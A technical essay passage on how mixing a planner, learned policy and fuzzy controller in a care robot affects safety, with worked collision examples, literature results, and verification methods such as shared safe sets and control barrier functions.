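# Verifying a robot controller that mixes a planner, a learned policy and a fuzzy controller

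## Sampling, blending and switching

A robot may have several decision methods, each of which can propose the next action. In a care robot these might be a planner that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, a policy learned by trial and error, and a controller made of fuzzy if-then rules. "Mixing" them can mean at least four things, and the robot behaves differently under each. Below, πᵢ(a | s) is the probability that method i proposes action a in state s (a deterministic method puts probability 1 on a single action), and w₁, …, wₙ are the mixture weights, which sum to 1.

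In a *per-step draw* the robot picks a method afresh at every decision, method i with probability wᵢ, and carries out that method's proposal. The mixture is then itself a policy:

π(a | s) = w₁π₁(a | s) + … + wₙπₙ(a | s)

In a *per-task draw* the robot picks once, when the task starts, and stays with that method to the end. The weights now apply to whole runs. If Pᵢ(h) is the probability that method i, working alone, produces the sequence h of states and actions, then

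P(h) = w₁P₁(h) + … + wₙPₙ(h)

*Blending* combines the proposals without any draw. Every method proposes an action aᵢ and the robot carries out the weighted average

a = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ

which only makes sense for actions that one can add up, such as speeds, forces or pressures. *Switching* hands the whole decision to one method, chosen by a fixed rule k on the state:

a = aₖ, with k = k(s)

In *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues (2026) design a care robot with two layers. The upper layer decides what to do next, and the lower layer carries it out by model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of motion under physical constraints and executes only the first step. They also give a short formula for choosing among decision methods at random, most plausibly with a new draw at every step. Their robot recomputes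 its plan at every step because it updates its models of costs and outcomes after every action. The random choice rules they list for the upper layer also work step by step. One of them, ε-greedy, takes the best-valued action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise any action at random, which amounts to a per-step draw between two simple methods. The upper layer chooses from a finite set of symbolic actions, and actions such as "fetch the medication" and "prepare the meal" can't be averaged, so blending could only happen lower down, where model predictive control turns the chosen action into continuous motion. A per-task draw is also possible, since a scheduler hands out tasks one at a time and the start of a task would be a natural moment to draw.

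### Ten steps to an obstacle

A small example shows how much these designs differ. A robot drives towards an obstacle at a fixed forward speed and reaches it after ten steps. By then it must be at least 0.5 m to the left or right of its original line. Method A moves it 0.1 m to the left at every step, and method B moves it 0.1 m to the right. With either method alone, the robot ends 1 m to the side and always clears the obstacle.

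With a per-task draw the robot never collides. The weights only decide how often it passes on the left.

When the controller blends the methods with weight w on method A, the robot moves 0.1 × (2w − 1) m sideways per step and ends 2w − 1 m from its line. This is too little to clear the obstacle when w is between 0.25 and 0.75. At w = 0.5, the robot always drives straight into it.

With a per-step draw the outcome depends on how many of the ten draws go to A. If A comes up k times, the robot ends 0.2k − 1 m to the left, so it collides when k is anything from 3 to 7. Adding up the binomial probabilities for those values gives the last column:

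| Weight of A | Per-task draw | Blending | Per-step draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never collides | always collides | collides in 89.1% of passes |
| 0.7 | never collides | always collides | 61.6% |
| 0.8 | never collides | never collides (0.6 m) | 32.2% |
| 0.9 | never collides | never collides (0.8 m) | 7.0% |
| 0.99 | never collides | never collides (0.98 m) | about 0.011% |

On average, the per-step draw follows the blended path, with an expected offset of 2w − 1 m. But in the row for 0.8, the offset has a standard deviation of about 0.25 m, and the blended path clears the limit by only 0.1 m.

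The scatter also depends on how often the robot decides. If the same approach is divided into a hundred steps of 1 cm, the collision rate at weight 0.9 falls from 7.0% to roughly four in a million, because the draws average out. At weight 0.5, the same averaging makes a collision practically certain. Any claim about a per-step mixture therefore has to include the decision rate.

Whether switching between A and B is safe depends on the rule. With the rule "A when on the line or left of it, otherwise B", the robot always gets past the obstacle. With the rule "A when on the line or right of it, otherwise B", it alternates between moving left and right until it hits the obstacle.

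This result is pessimistic because the methods ignore where the robot has drifted. Methods that react to the drift would do better. Suppose that once the robot is off its line, both methods steer toward the side it is already on. The first draw then determines the side, the remaining nine change nothing, and the robot never collides under the per-step draw either. A planner that replans from the current state partly behaves this way, but it helps less if the other methods keep pulling the robot away from the plan, which the definition of a mixture allows.

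### When many draws can imitate one

In a Markov decision process, the standard model in which the next state depends by fixed probabilities on the current state and action, every per-task mixture has the same expected costs as some policy that draws afresh at every step. This classical result seems, at first sight, to make the choice between a per-task and a per-step draw unimportant.

The construction is short, at least when each method looks only at the current state. Let Pᵢ(sₜ = s) be the probability that method i, working alone, has brought the robot to state s at step t. In that state and at that step, draw method i with the weight

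vᵢ(s, t) = wᵢPᵢ(sₜ = s) / [w₁P₁(sₜ = s) + … + wₙPₙ(sₜ = s)]

Both controllers start in the same state. If they have the same probability of being in each state at some step, these weights give them the same probability of taking each action there. Because the environment is the same, they also have the same distribution over states at the next step. Their state and action probabilities therefore match at every step. An expected sum of costs per step depends only on these probabilities, so it is the same for both controllers. The probability of a collision is also the same, because it is such a sum with a cost of 1 for the first collision and 0 otherwise.

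By Bayes' rule, the weight vᵢ(s, t) is the probability that the per-task draw chose method i, given that the robot is in state s at step t. It depends on the state because the state is evidence about the draw. In the obstacle example with w = 0.5, both weights start at 0.5. If the robot is 0.1 m to the left one step later, only method A could have put it there, so A's weight is 1. The equivalent per-step policy therefore, in effect, draws once and keeps the result. A per-step draw with weights fixed at 0.5 is a different controller, and it collides in 89.1% of passes, while the equivalent policy never collides.

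Controllers with equal expected costs can also produce different runs. Suppose two methods take different routes that cross in a doorway. Method A has a cost of 0 both before and after the doorway, method B has a cost of 10 before and 10 after, and each has weight 0.5. Drawing one method per task gives a total cost of either 0 or 20. The equivalent per-step policy draws again in the doorway, regardless of which route the robot took to get there, so half of all runs have a total cost of 10. The mean is 10 either way, but the difference matters if the worst runs are a concern or if the robot should finish with the method it started with.

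### The dispute over averaging commands

Blending has its longest record in shared control, where a person and a program steer the same machine, such as a wheelchair. Trautman points out in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) that the weighted average of two safe trajectories can be unsafe. In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016), he adds that linear blending can fail even among stationary obstacles. He calls some of these failures "catastrophically suboptimal" and says it can be very hard to predict when one will happen.

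Trautman argues that a linear blend fails because it keeps only one intended action each for the operator and the program, and discards everything else either might do. An operator who steers left around a pillar may also be content to go right, but the blend loses that information when it reduces the operator's intentions to a single command. Trautman's scheme keeps a joint probability distribution over what the operator, the robot and the people around it may do, and chooses from that without a separate averaging step. He claims that this is optimal for safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator. His counterexample to linear blending looks solid, and the obstacle above is an instance of it. The optimality claim is harder to accept as it stands, since it presumably holds only to the extent that the distribution is right about the people.

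*VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) averages an operator's joypad command with the command of an obstacle-avoidance module, using a constant weight, and describes the resulting velocities as safe. The formula does not guarantee this. If the operator pushes forward at full speed, the module commands a stop and each has weight 0.5, the robot continues at half speed. The module computes a new command as the robot moves, which may well prevent a collision, but that safety depends on the feedback and the distances involved and would need a separate argument.

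Another approach is to average probabilities instead of commands. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) gives the example of a person who commands "up" and a program that commands "right", where no single command lies between the two. If both sides choose with some randomness, their probabilities can always be blended. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) defines this blend on a Markov decision process, using a function b(s) between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight each side gets in state s. The program should get most of the weight in states where, for example, a wheelchair is likely to hit a vacuum cleaner that the user lacks information about.

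Both works call this blending, but in the terms used here it is a per-step draw with weights that depend on the state. Switching is the special case in which b(s) is always 0 or 1, as the 2019 work notes. Drawing one action at each step removes part of Trautman's problem, because the robot only carries out actions that one side proposed. However, the robot can still collide. In the obstacle example, each action comes from a method that passes safely on its own, yet at equal weights the robot collides nine times out of ten. Making b depend on the state can fix this, and the equivalence result also requires that dependence.

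The disagreement seems to depend on the shape of the set of safe actions. If every action between two safe actions is also safe, any weighted average of safe actions is safe. For example, two methods that both pass an obstacle on the left can be blended in any proportion. If the safe actions form separate groups, such as passing on the left or on the right, an average can steer the robot into the obstacle. A designer who wants to blend therefore has to show that the proposed actions never come from different groups, or that another mechanism keeps the robot safe when they do.

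### Fusing a learned policy with a hand-written controller

Several research groups have built and tested such combinations. Most pair a learned policy that performs well in familiar states with a slower but more dependable hand-written controller, which this literature calls a "control prior".

Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Controller Fusion*, treat each method's output as a bell curve over actions and multiply the two curves. If the learned policy has mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and the controller μ₂ and σ₂², the product is again a bell curve, with

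mean = (μ₁σ₂² + μ₂σ₁²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²) and variance = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

The robot draws its action from this curve. The curve's mean is a blend of the methods, with weights that depend on the state, and a method with a narrower curve gets more weight. To estimate the width for the learned policy, the researchers trained five copies from different random starts and measured how much they disagreed, assuming that copies agree in familiar states and disagree in new ones. For the controller, they added simulated noise to the laser readings and recorded how much its output changed. The output often hardly changed, so they set a minimum variance of 0.2 by trial to keep the controller from overriding the policy. This minimum effectively limits the controller's weight in the blend, and the researchers describe it as a setting for how risk-averse the robot may be.

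In simulated environments that the policy had not been trained on, the fused controller scored 0.728 on a measure that combines success with path efficiency, against 0.666 for the hand-written controller and 0.608 for the policy alone. On a real robot in a cluttered office, the policy alone collided on both test routes. The fused controller finished them in 184 and 131 seconds, and the hand-written controller in 271 and 148. A standard navigation planner took 154 and 153 seconds, so it was faster than the fused controller on the first route and slower on the second, though two routes are a small sample.

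The paper acknowledges that the fused distribution stagnates when both methods are confident about completely different actions. In the obstacle example, if the two methods have equal variances, the formula gives a mean of zero, which is straight ahead, and a variance half that of either method. The combination therefore has more confidence in driving into the obstacle than A had in going left or B in going right. The paper suggests falling back on the hand-written controller whenever the two methods disagree totally, which would be switching.

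The same group developed the idea further in *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021), where they derive the product of the two curves from Bayes' rule and use it in training as well as in deployment. Older methods choose at random at each step between the policy, the controller and arbitrary exploration, with weights that don't depend on the state. Rana and colleagues consider this unsuitable for robots because the choice is made without regard to whether the actions are safe. For their own scheme, they assume, but do not prove, that the hand-written controller is risk-averse and keeps the robot safe.

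Real-robot results for the Bayesian version appear in Rana, Dasagi and colleagues' *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots* (2021). In office navigation the fused controller took 135 and 117 seconds on two routes, about half the time of the hand-written controller (274 and 277) and of the standard planner (263 and 258). The policy alone collided on both routes again. In the other task a robot arm had to reach a target while keeping its joints in a position from which it could still move freely:

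| Controller | Targets reached | Average freedom of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 98.2% | 0.0629 |
| Learned policy | 78.6% | 0.0803 |
| Fused | 98.2% | 0.0836 |

The fusion kept the success rate of the dependable method and increased freedom of movement by about a third. No other result in this literature makes a better case for combining methods. The group says it prefers smooth fusion to switching because abrupt changes between policy and controller had produced jittery motion and noisy control signals in earlier work, including its own.

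### Weights that follow the learner's uncertainty

Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning*, return to plain blending but let the weight move. The robot, here a simulated racing car, carries out

a = (1 − λ) × a_controller + λ × a_learned

and λ depends on a group of critics, networks trained to predict how much reward will follow an action. When the critics' predictions are close together, λ takes its upper limit. When the predictions spread beyond a set bound, λ drops to its lower limit, and in between it changes linearly. Each step's spread sets the weight for the next step.

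A toy experiment in the same work shows a problem with mixing separately built methods. A cart has to balance a pole using a mixture of a learned policy and a hand-written controller, each with a fixed weight of 0.5. The controller is deliberately bad and always pushes left. Cramer and colleagues compare learners that differ in what they know about the mixing. One learns the action that the cart as a whole should carry out. When the pole is upright and at rest, it correctly proposes no force, but the mixture adds the controller's push and the pole falls. A learner trained on the effect of its own proposal after mixing compensates for the push and succeeds. If the weight changes over time, the learner also has to observe the current weight. So a policy that proposes the right action in every state can still fail in the mixture, and a policy trained for one set of weights may not suit another.

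On the racing track, a fixed weight of 0.5 for the learned policy meant the car left the track less often in training but drove much more slowly, and a weight of 0.7 shifted the balance towards speed. The adaptive weight avoided most of this trade-off. The researchers then tested ten trained models on ten unfamiliar tracks without further training. The hand-written controller alone finished every run, while two versions of the adaptive blend finished 97% and 95% of runs at higher speed.

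In all eight failures, the critics disagreed as they should and the weight moved to the controller, but the controller could not save the car. The controller never failed when it drove alone, presumably because it never took a corner at the learned policy's speed. Falling back on a safe method is safe only from states in which that method still works, and the other method may already have taken the system out of those states.

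Some blends need less care. In *A Hybrid Adaptive Controller for Soft Robot Interchangeability*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2023) steer a soft, air-driven robot arm with a fixed blend that gives a weight of 0.9 to a neural network trained in advance on one specimen and 0.1 to a simple linear model that the controller refits at every step to the specimen in use. They found the 0.1 by trial and error. The tip followed its target path with an average error of 3.3% of the workspace (roughly 2 mm) when they connected the air valves in a different arrangement, and 4.3% (roughly 2.6 mm) on other specimens from the same mould. Averaging is unproblematic here because both methods estimate the pressure that brings the tip to the next point, and choosing a pressure between the two estimates doesn't steer the arm into an obstacle.

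### Switching by rule, and a draw that works

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, use fuzzy rules to decide whether control should pass between a human operator and an autonomous navigation program, not to propose actions as the care robot's rules do. The input is the gap, smoothed over time, between the speed at which an idealised planner would approach the goal and the robot's actual speed. The first version switched control whenever the gap exceeded 0.07 m/s, but the researchers dropped it because it switched too often in a pilot trial.

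The replacement has three rules. If the gap is small or medium, control stays where it is. If the gap is large, control switches when the robot is not reversing but stays where it is when the robot is reversing, because whoever is driving is probably backing out of trouble. In a simulated search task, this improved navigation and operator workload compared with letting operators alone decide when to switch. On a physical robot, a new problem appeared when the operator and the switching program made conflicting control decisions. Even a deterministic rule needed tuning to prevent too much switching, and choosing a controller at random at each step with fixed weights causes constant switching by design.

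In *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*, Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026) give a working example of sampling at each step. They train a robot arm to push a fragile peg into a hole. The policy samples either position control (go to this point) or force control (press this hard) fifteen times a second, separately for each direction of movement. Brown and colleagues chose sampling over blending because blending can combine a position command and a force command that contradict each other along the same axis.

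In 500 simulated trials the arm broke no pegs, while a policy that used only position control broke 1.6% of them. On the real arm, with errors of up to 7.5 mm in the assumed location of an 8 mm hole, it succeeded in 68% of attempts, compared with 33% for the position-only policy. A rival method that adjusts the arm's stiffness succeeded about as often but pressed harder, so the draw is one good solution among others.

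The random draw works because its probabilities come from the observation. Force control is dangerous in free space, where nothing pushes back and the arm can accelerate without limit. An added training signal ties the choice to contact, and the trained policy uses force control in 84% of the steps with contact and in 2.9% of those without. With a fixed weight of 0.1 on force control, the same arm would draw it about three times every two seconds in each direction, whether or not it was touching anything. The policy also learns both kinds of command together with the draw, whereas a care robot would combine methods that different people built for different purposes.

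## What proofs about each method cover, and why they do not add up

Planners, learned policies and fuzzy controllers come from different fields, each with its own ways of proving things about its controllers. Proving each method safe with its own field's tools is useful, but these proofs cover less than it may seem. Combining them to verify the whole controller also requires a further condition that none of them establishes.

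### Checking a plan against its model

A planner searches a *domain model*, which lists facts that can be true or false and, for every action, the facts it requires (its preconditions) and the facts it changes (its effects). Checking a finished plan is easy. A program starts from the initial facts and, for each action in turn, confirms that the preconditions hold and applies the effects. It then tests whether the goal holds. This check doesn't depend on how the planner found the plan, so it catches any invalid plan that a bug in the search produces.

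In the medication task of Kungurtsev and colleagues, the robot may deliver only if it has the medicine and the supplement and has checked that both are correct. Every plan that passes the test therefore delivers only checked items. Similarly, the robot may move only if its battery holds enough charge to reach the nearest charger.

Model checking extends such results from one plan to all plans. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that a model checker explores every execution of a discrete model. It either confirms that all of them satisfy a specification, such as "no delivery before the check", or returns an execution that violates it.

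All of this depends on how well the model describes the task. In the meal task of Kungurtsev and colleagues, the goal is a palatable, assembled and delivered meal and doesn't include a clean workspace, so a valid plan includes cleaning only if some later action requires it.

The model can also get the effects of actions wrong. The medication model has one action for a check that finds the right medicine and another for a check that finds the wrong one, so the plan fixes the result of the check in advance. If the robot grips the wrong box by accident, the model no longer describes its situation.

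Kungurtsev and colleagues also accept that the robot can't identify the true transitions from what it observes, so its model keeps changing during use. A plan that was valid under an earlier version of the model may therefore fail under a later one.

### Bounds on a learned policy

A learned policy has no preconditions to check, but one can prove that its network's output satisfies a given condition for every input in a given region. For example, one can prove that the commanded speed stays below 0.1 m/s whenever a person is within half a metre.

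The leading tools compute two linear functions of the input, one that lies below the network's output everywhere in the region and one that lies above it. If the worst values of these bounds satisfy the condition, the proof is complete. The bounds are usually too loose at first, so the tool splits the region, or splits on whether a particular neuron is active, and computes tighter bounds for each part. It stops when it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

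An annual competition compares these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of test problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools from eleven teams. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the bound-and-split scheme. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150 and "unknown" scores zero.

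The organisers also had to tighten their rules on counterexamples. Earlier rounds allowed a small numerical tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Many of the algorithms implicitly assume exact real-number arithmetic, but the network runs in rounded arithmetic, so the running program can violate a proved condition when a value is very close to the condition's limit.

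A proof of this kind covers one decision. Whether the robot collides depends on many successive decisions and the physics between them, which is a separate problem with its own tools. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) draws the same distinction and lists scalability and the narrow range of expressible properties among the current challenges.

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) was an early method for verifying a neural network and the machine it controls as a closed loop. It relies on the fact that the sigmoid, a common S-shaped neuron function, solves a simple differential equation. Each layer of the network can therefore be rewritten as a short stretch of motion, so a tool that tracks a vehicle's possible motions can track the network too.

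Their first test was a standard learning problem in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. The system has two state variables, position and speed, and the network had two layers of 16 neurons. They divided the starting positions into thirteen intervals and proved for twelve of them that the car gets up the hill within 112 steps with a score of at least 90. These proofs took about three hours of computing in total. The thirteenth interval failed, and a start from its far end scored 88.

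In their other test, a network with two layers of 20 neurons controlled a quadrotor with six state variables. They proved that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 m of its planned path for 30 steps if it starts within 5 cm of the path in each horizontal direction, with no speed relative to it.

The tools have become much faster since. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared six of them, including their own, on twelve standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 steps. Four of the twelve specifications turned out to be false. A selection of the true ones:

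| System | State variables | Steps | Fastest proof by any tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 2.4 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 13.3 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 265.1 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | none |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | none |

The largest systems with a successful proof in this comparison have six state variables, the same number as the 2018 quadrotor. The comparison modelled the physics in discrete time steps, and Akinwande and colleagues warn that results for continuous time don't automatically carry over. They also write that current solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of practical applications. A care robot that has to represent its own motion, a person and a room full of furniture seems far too complex for these solvers to verify as a single problem.

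### Stability and gaps in fuzzy rules

Fuzzy controllers of the Takagi-Sugeno type allow a different kind of proof. Each rule pairs a fuzzy condition with a linear formula, and the controller outputs an average of the formulas, weighted by how far each condition holds. One can describe the machine in the same way. Let hᵢ(x) be the degree to which rule i applies in state x, scaled so that the degrees sum to 1. If the machine follows the formula Aᵢx + Bᵢu where rule i applies, and the controller's rule j commands u = Kⱼx, the next state is

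x⁺ = Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢ(x) hⱼ(x) Gᵢⱼ x, with Gᵢⱼ = Aᵢ + BᵢKⱼ

To prove that the state settles at zero, one looks for a symmetric matrix P that makes V(x) = xᵀPx positive everywhere except at zero and that satisfies, for every pair of rules,

GᵢⱼᵀPGᵢⱼ − P ≺ 0

The sign ≺ 0 means that the matrix M on the left satisfies xᵀMx < 0 for every nonzero x, so each pair of rules, taken alone, would reduce V. The actual next state is a weighted average of the states that the pairs would produce. Because V is convex, its value at that average is at most the weighted average of its values at those states, so V falls at every step. Such a V is called a Lyapunov function. The conditions are called *linear matrix inequalities* because they are linear in P, and standard solvers handle them quickly. If the solver finds no P, the controller may still be stable, but this method can't show it.

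A single fuzzy controller already mixes its rules, with weights hᵢ(x) that change with the state. The proof holds for all of these weights because the same matrix P works for every pair of rules. A different matrix for each pair would not be enough, because stable controllers can become unstable when mixed.

The care robot's fuzzy controller mostly needs another kind of proof, because at the upper level it chooses among actions such as "go to the pharmacy", and no quantity there should shrink to zero. A solver for logic and arithmetic can instead check whether any input makes the rules go wrong. Kungurtsev and colleagues illustrate their controller with two rules: if fact 1 is highly true and fact 2 is hardly true, take action 1; if fact 2 is highly true, take action 2. A solver would find that when neither fact is true, no rule applies and the controller has no output. These rules are only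 an illustration, but such a gap would be easy to miss by eye in a base of fifty rules.

The solver can also search for a state in which the controller proposes to deliver a medicine the robot has not checked. If an exhaustive search finds none, the controller will not propose such a delivery in any state, however the robot reached it. The proofs for the car and the quadrotor, by contrast, assume particular starting states.

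### The tempting argument

With a proof for each method in hand, it is natural to reason as follows:

1. Each method is safe.
2. At every step, the robot carries out an action that one of the methods proposed.
3. Therefore the mixture is safe.

The second statement is true of per-step draws, per-task draws and switching, but not of blending.

The problem is in the first statement, where "safe" means "safe from the starting states assumed in the proof". Write I for the set of these starting states and Rᵢ for the states that method i reaches from I when it works alone. The proof shows that Rᵢ contains no unsafe state. But under a per-step draw, method i must also act in states that the other methods have led to, and many of these lie outside Rᵢ. In the earlier example, the robot hit the obstacle within ten steps, although each of the two methods was safe alone.

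A proof may cover only a narrow set of starting states. Ivanov and colleagues verified the car on the hill only for starts at rest. If another method drives first and hands over at the same position while the car is moving, the proof doesn't apply, although the network may well still work. The quadrotor proof has a similar limit. It covers starts within 5 cm of the path but allows the quadrotor to drift up to 0.32 m away, so it can't be applied again from wherever the first 30 steps end, even if no other method is involved.

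Tests of a single method have this limit too. In simulations by Kungurtsev and colleagues, a planner chose all the task-level actions, and the robot completed every task in 25 runs of 40 tasks each, half of them medication deliveries. This is good evidence about the states this planner reaches, but little evidence about the states a learned policy might reach.

Some of the components that their formula mixes can't satisfy the first statement in any useful sense. The ε-greedy rule, for instance, can pick a random action whose preconditions aren't met, so it is safe only if every action is safe in every state the robot can reach. Another option gives every action a nonzero probability that depends on its estimated value V. As printed, that probability is proportional to e^(−V), which makes the worst actions the most likely, since the greedy rule treats the action with the largest V as the best.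 This is presumably a sign error, but correcting it would only make unsafe actions rarer.

One could instead verify the mixture as a single controller, but the tool would then have to allow for every method at every step. With three methods and 30 steps, there are 3³⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, possible sequences of methods. Tools can avoid listing them by merging the possible states after each step into one larger set, but that set also contains states that no sequence produces, which may make the proof fail.

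### A set that every method keeps

The argument does hold if the methods all keep the same set of safe states. A method *keeps* a set C of safe states if, from any state in C, every action it might propose leads only to states in C, under any disturbance the model allows.

*If every method keeps C and the robot starts in C, then a robot that draws among the methods never leaves C, whatever the weights are.*

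The proof is by induction. The robot starts in C. Suppose it is in C at step t. The draw picks a method, which proposes an action. Since the method keeps C, the robot is still in C at step t + 1.

The proof does not use the weights, so the result holds even if they change from step to step, depend on the state or come from a faulty learning rule. It also covers switching between methods and drawing one method per task, since both only restrict which method acts when.

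Compared with the tempting argument, the proof for each method must cover more states but less time. It must show that the method behaves well for one step from every state in C, including states the method would never reach by itself. For a network, this problem can at least be set up in the closed-loop tools, with C as the set of starting states and a horizon of one step, but the state space may still be too large for them.

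For a finite model, we can find the largest possible C, the largest shared safe set, by starting with all safe states and repeatedly removing every state from which some method might leave the set, until there are none left to remove. The resulting set may be empty. In the obstacle example, the states that remain with ten steps to go are those at least 1.5 m to the side, because the robot must stay safe even if it makes all ten moves in the wrong direction. The robot starts on the line, at 0 m, so it starts outside this set.

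Well-chosen weights can't replace a shared safe set if the robot must avoid harm with certainty. Suppose that in a finite model every method has a positive weight in every state, and the mixture never reaches an unsafe state. Let C be the set of all states the mixture can reach, all of which are safe. Any method might be chosen next in any of these states, so the mixture can reach every state that a method can reach from C. No method can therefore leave C, which makes C a shared safe set. Lowering a dangerous method's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 makes an accident less likely, but only a weight of zero in the dangerous states rules it out.

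The care robot may come close to having such a set for collisions. Whichever method chooses a symbolic action, model predictive control plans the motion under constraints that keep the robot away from obstacles. These constraints also apply during the minutes between symbolic decisions. But model predictive control keeps the robot in the set only if its optimisation problem still has a solution at the next step, which a short planning horizon doesn't guarantee by itself. Kungurtsev and colleagues also describe a version of the fuzzy controller that sends commands directly to the motors, without model predictive control. If that version is part of the mixture, it has to keep the robot in the set on its own.

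### Averages and barrier functions

Blending the methods' commands can take the robot out of C even if each method alone would keep it there. For each state x in C, let U(x) be the set of commands after which the robot is still in C. Every method proposes a command in U(x), and their weighted average is also in U(x), for any weights, if U(x) is *convex*, meaning that every command between two commands in U(x) is also in U(x). The same induction as before then shows that the robot stays in C.

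U(x) is convex if C is convex and the next state is a linear function of the command plus a term that depends only on the current state. The regions where V(x) stays below a fixed value, with V taken from the stability proof for fuzzy rules, are convex and can serve as C.

*Control barrier functions* achieve the same for many machines whose safe set is not convex. The machine must be *control-affine*, which means that the command enters its equation of motion linearly:

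ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

The designer chooses a smooth function b that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a margin. A command u is admissible if

∇b(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αb(x)

for a fixed α > 0. The left side is the rate at which b changes. The robot may approach the edge of the safe set, but the closer it gets, the more slowly it must do so. It follows that b at time t is at least its starting value times e^(−αt), which never falls below zero.

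The condition is linear in u, so the admissible commands form a half-space, which is convex. Several obstacles give several half-spaces, and their intersection is convex too, as long as the limits of the motors are. One can also see directly why blending works. If each uᵢ satisfies the condition and the weights sum to 1, then

∇b · (f + g Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇b · (f + guᵢ) ≥ −αb

The methods must share b, but each can use its own α. The blend then satisfies the condition with the largest α.

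Suppose a robot whose speed follows its command directly is 0.2 m from the margin around an obstacle, and α is 1 per second. Each method may approach at 0.2 m/s at most. Both approach at that limit, while method A also moves left at 0.3 m/s and method B moves right at 0.3 m/s. At equal weights, the sideways motions cancel and the blend heads straight for the obstacle at 0.2 m/s. At a gap of 0.1 m, both methods have to slow to 0.1 m/s, and so does the blend. The robot creeps up to the margin and stays there, so it avoids a collision but never gets past the obstacle.

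The robot in the earlier example collided because its forward speed was fixed. Here, braking makes the set of admissible commands convex, but it also means the robot can get stuck. Drawing a method at each step can also keep the robot from making progress, because methods that share a safe set can keep undoing one another's work inside it.

A heavy robot can't change its speed instantly, so b has to take the braking distance into account. A digital controller holds each command for a short time, so the safe set needs a margin for that. Finding a suitable b is often the hardest part. The same functions can also filter commands while the robot runs.

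### What goes wrong with a medicine

The intended medication plan has eight actions: go to a pharmacy, collect the antibiotic, check it, go to a supply room, collect the vitamin D, check it, approach the bed, and deliver. A shared safe set for this task would contain only states in which every item at the bedside has passed its check, the robot has enough battery to reach a charger, and its record of its location and what it holds is correct. The planner maintains these conditions as far as its model is correct, but the mixed controller can violate each of them.

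The robot may stop between collecting and checking. If one of three equally likely methods is drawn at random for each action, the planner chooses all eight actions in 1 run out of 6,561. Even if the planner has a weight of 0.9, it does so in only 43% of runs. The other methods may happen to choose the same actions, but the robot will rarely carry out the whole plan that passed validation.

Interruptions happen without a mixture too. In the scheduling rules of Kungurtsev and colleagues, a request for entertainment waits until the medication task is over, but a request for help with the toilet stops every other task. If that request comes after the robot collects a medicine but before it checks it, the robot could arrive beside the person with the unchecked medicine in its gripper. This never happens in the planned order, because the check comes straight after collection.

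The planner recovers well from an interruption. If the record shows that the robot has a medicine but has not checked it, the precondition for delivery fails and the new plan begins with a check. The danger is what the other methods do in the meantime.

**The learned policy can ignore preconditions.** The requirement that all items have passed their check belongs to the planner's model. The mixture formula does not impose it on the learned policy, which may have learned that quick deliveries earn good ratings. If the policy chooses "deliver" right after collection, model predictive control steers the robot safely around the furniture to the bed, because its constraints cover motion and not medicines. The planner's goal in this task is only that the robot has delivered, so the planner generates no further actions once the robot records the delivery.

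The same problem arises with battery charge. A policy that isn't bound by the charging precondition can drive the robot so far that it can no longer reach a charger. Handing control back to the planner doesn't help then, because the precondition for moving no longer holds and the planner has no valid plan.

Elsewhere in the same work, Kungurtsev and colleagues describe a remedy in which expert-written rules first select the permitted actions in each state, and the learned policy only ranks those actions. The theorem would apply if every method in the mixture, including random exploration, had to choose from the same permitted actions, and if those actions kept the state in the set. Their definition of the mixture does not include this restriction.

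**Memory can be out of date.** The robot can measure its position at any time, but it has to rely on a stored record of whether it has checked a medicine. Suppose the planner checks the antibiotic, and the learned policy then puts it down and picks up a painkiller. If the record still shows "medicine correct", all preconditions for delivery are met according to the record, and the planner delivers the wrong medicine by a valid plan.

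In the care-robot design, the rule that updates the symbolic state uses the previous state, the latest sensor-based estimates and the last symbolic action. These inputs could be enough to detect the exchange if there was a symbolic action. But the version of the fuzzy controller that commands the motors directly produces no symbolic actions, so the update rule has no action to use, whatever the controller does with the medicine.

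In the theorem's terms, the state has to include every method's memory, and each method must keep its memory correct while the others act. A designer could safely delete the result of a check whenever another method has acted. But after the first check the planner needs five more actions in a row to finish, and with equal weights it gets them in one attempt out of 243 on average. Unless the robot can repeat its checks at the bedside, it will spend most of its time going back to check the medicine.

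**The planner and the fuzzy estimate may place the robot in different locations.** The planner places it wherever its last action should have taken it, while the fuzzy estimate uses its measured position. The estimate gives a location the value 1 if the robot is within a metre of its centre and 0 if it is more than five metres away, falling linearly in between. The robot counts as being there when the value is at least 0.7, which means within 2.2 m of the centre, a loose tolerance for putting a cup of pills on a table.

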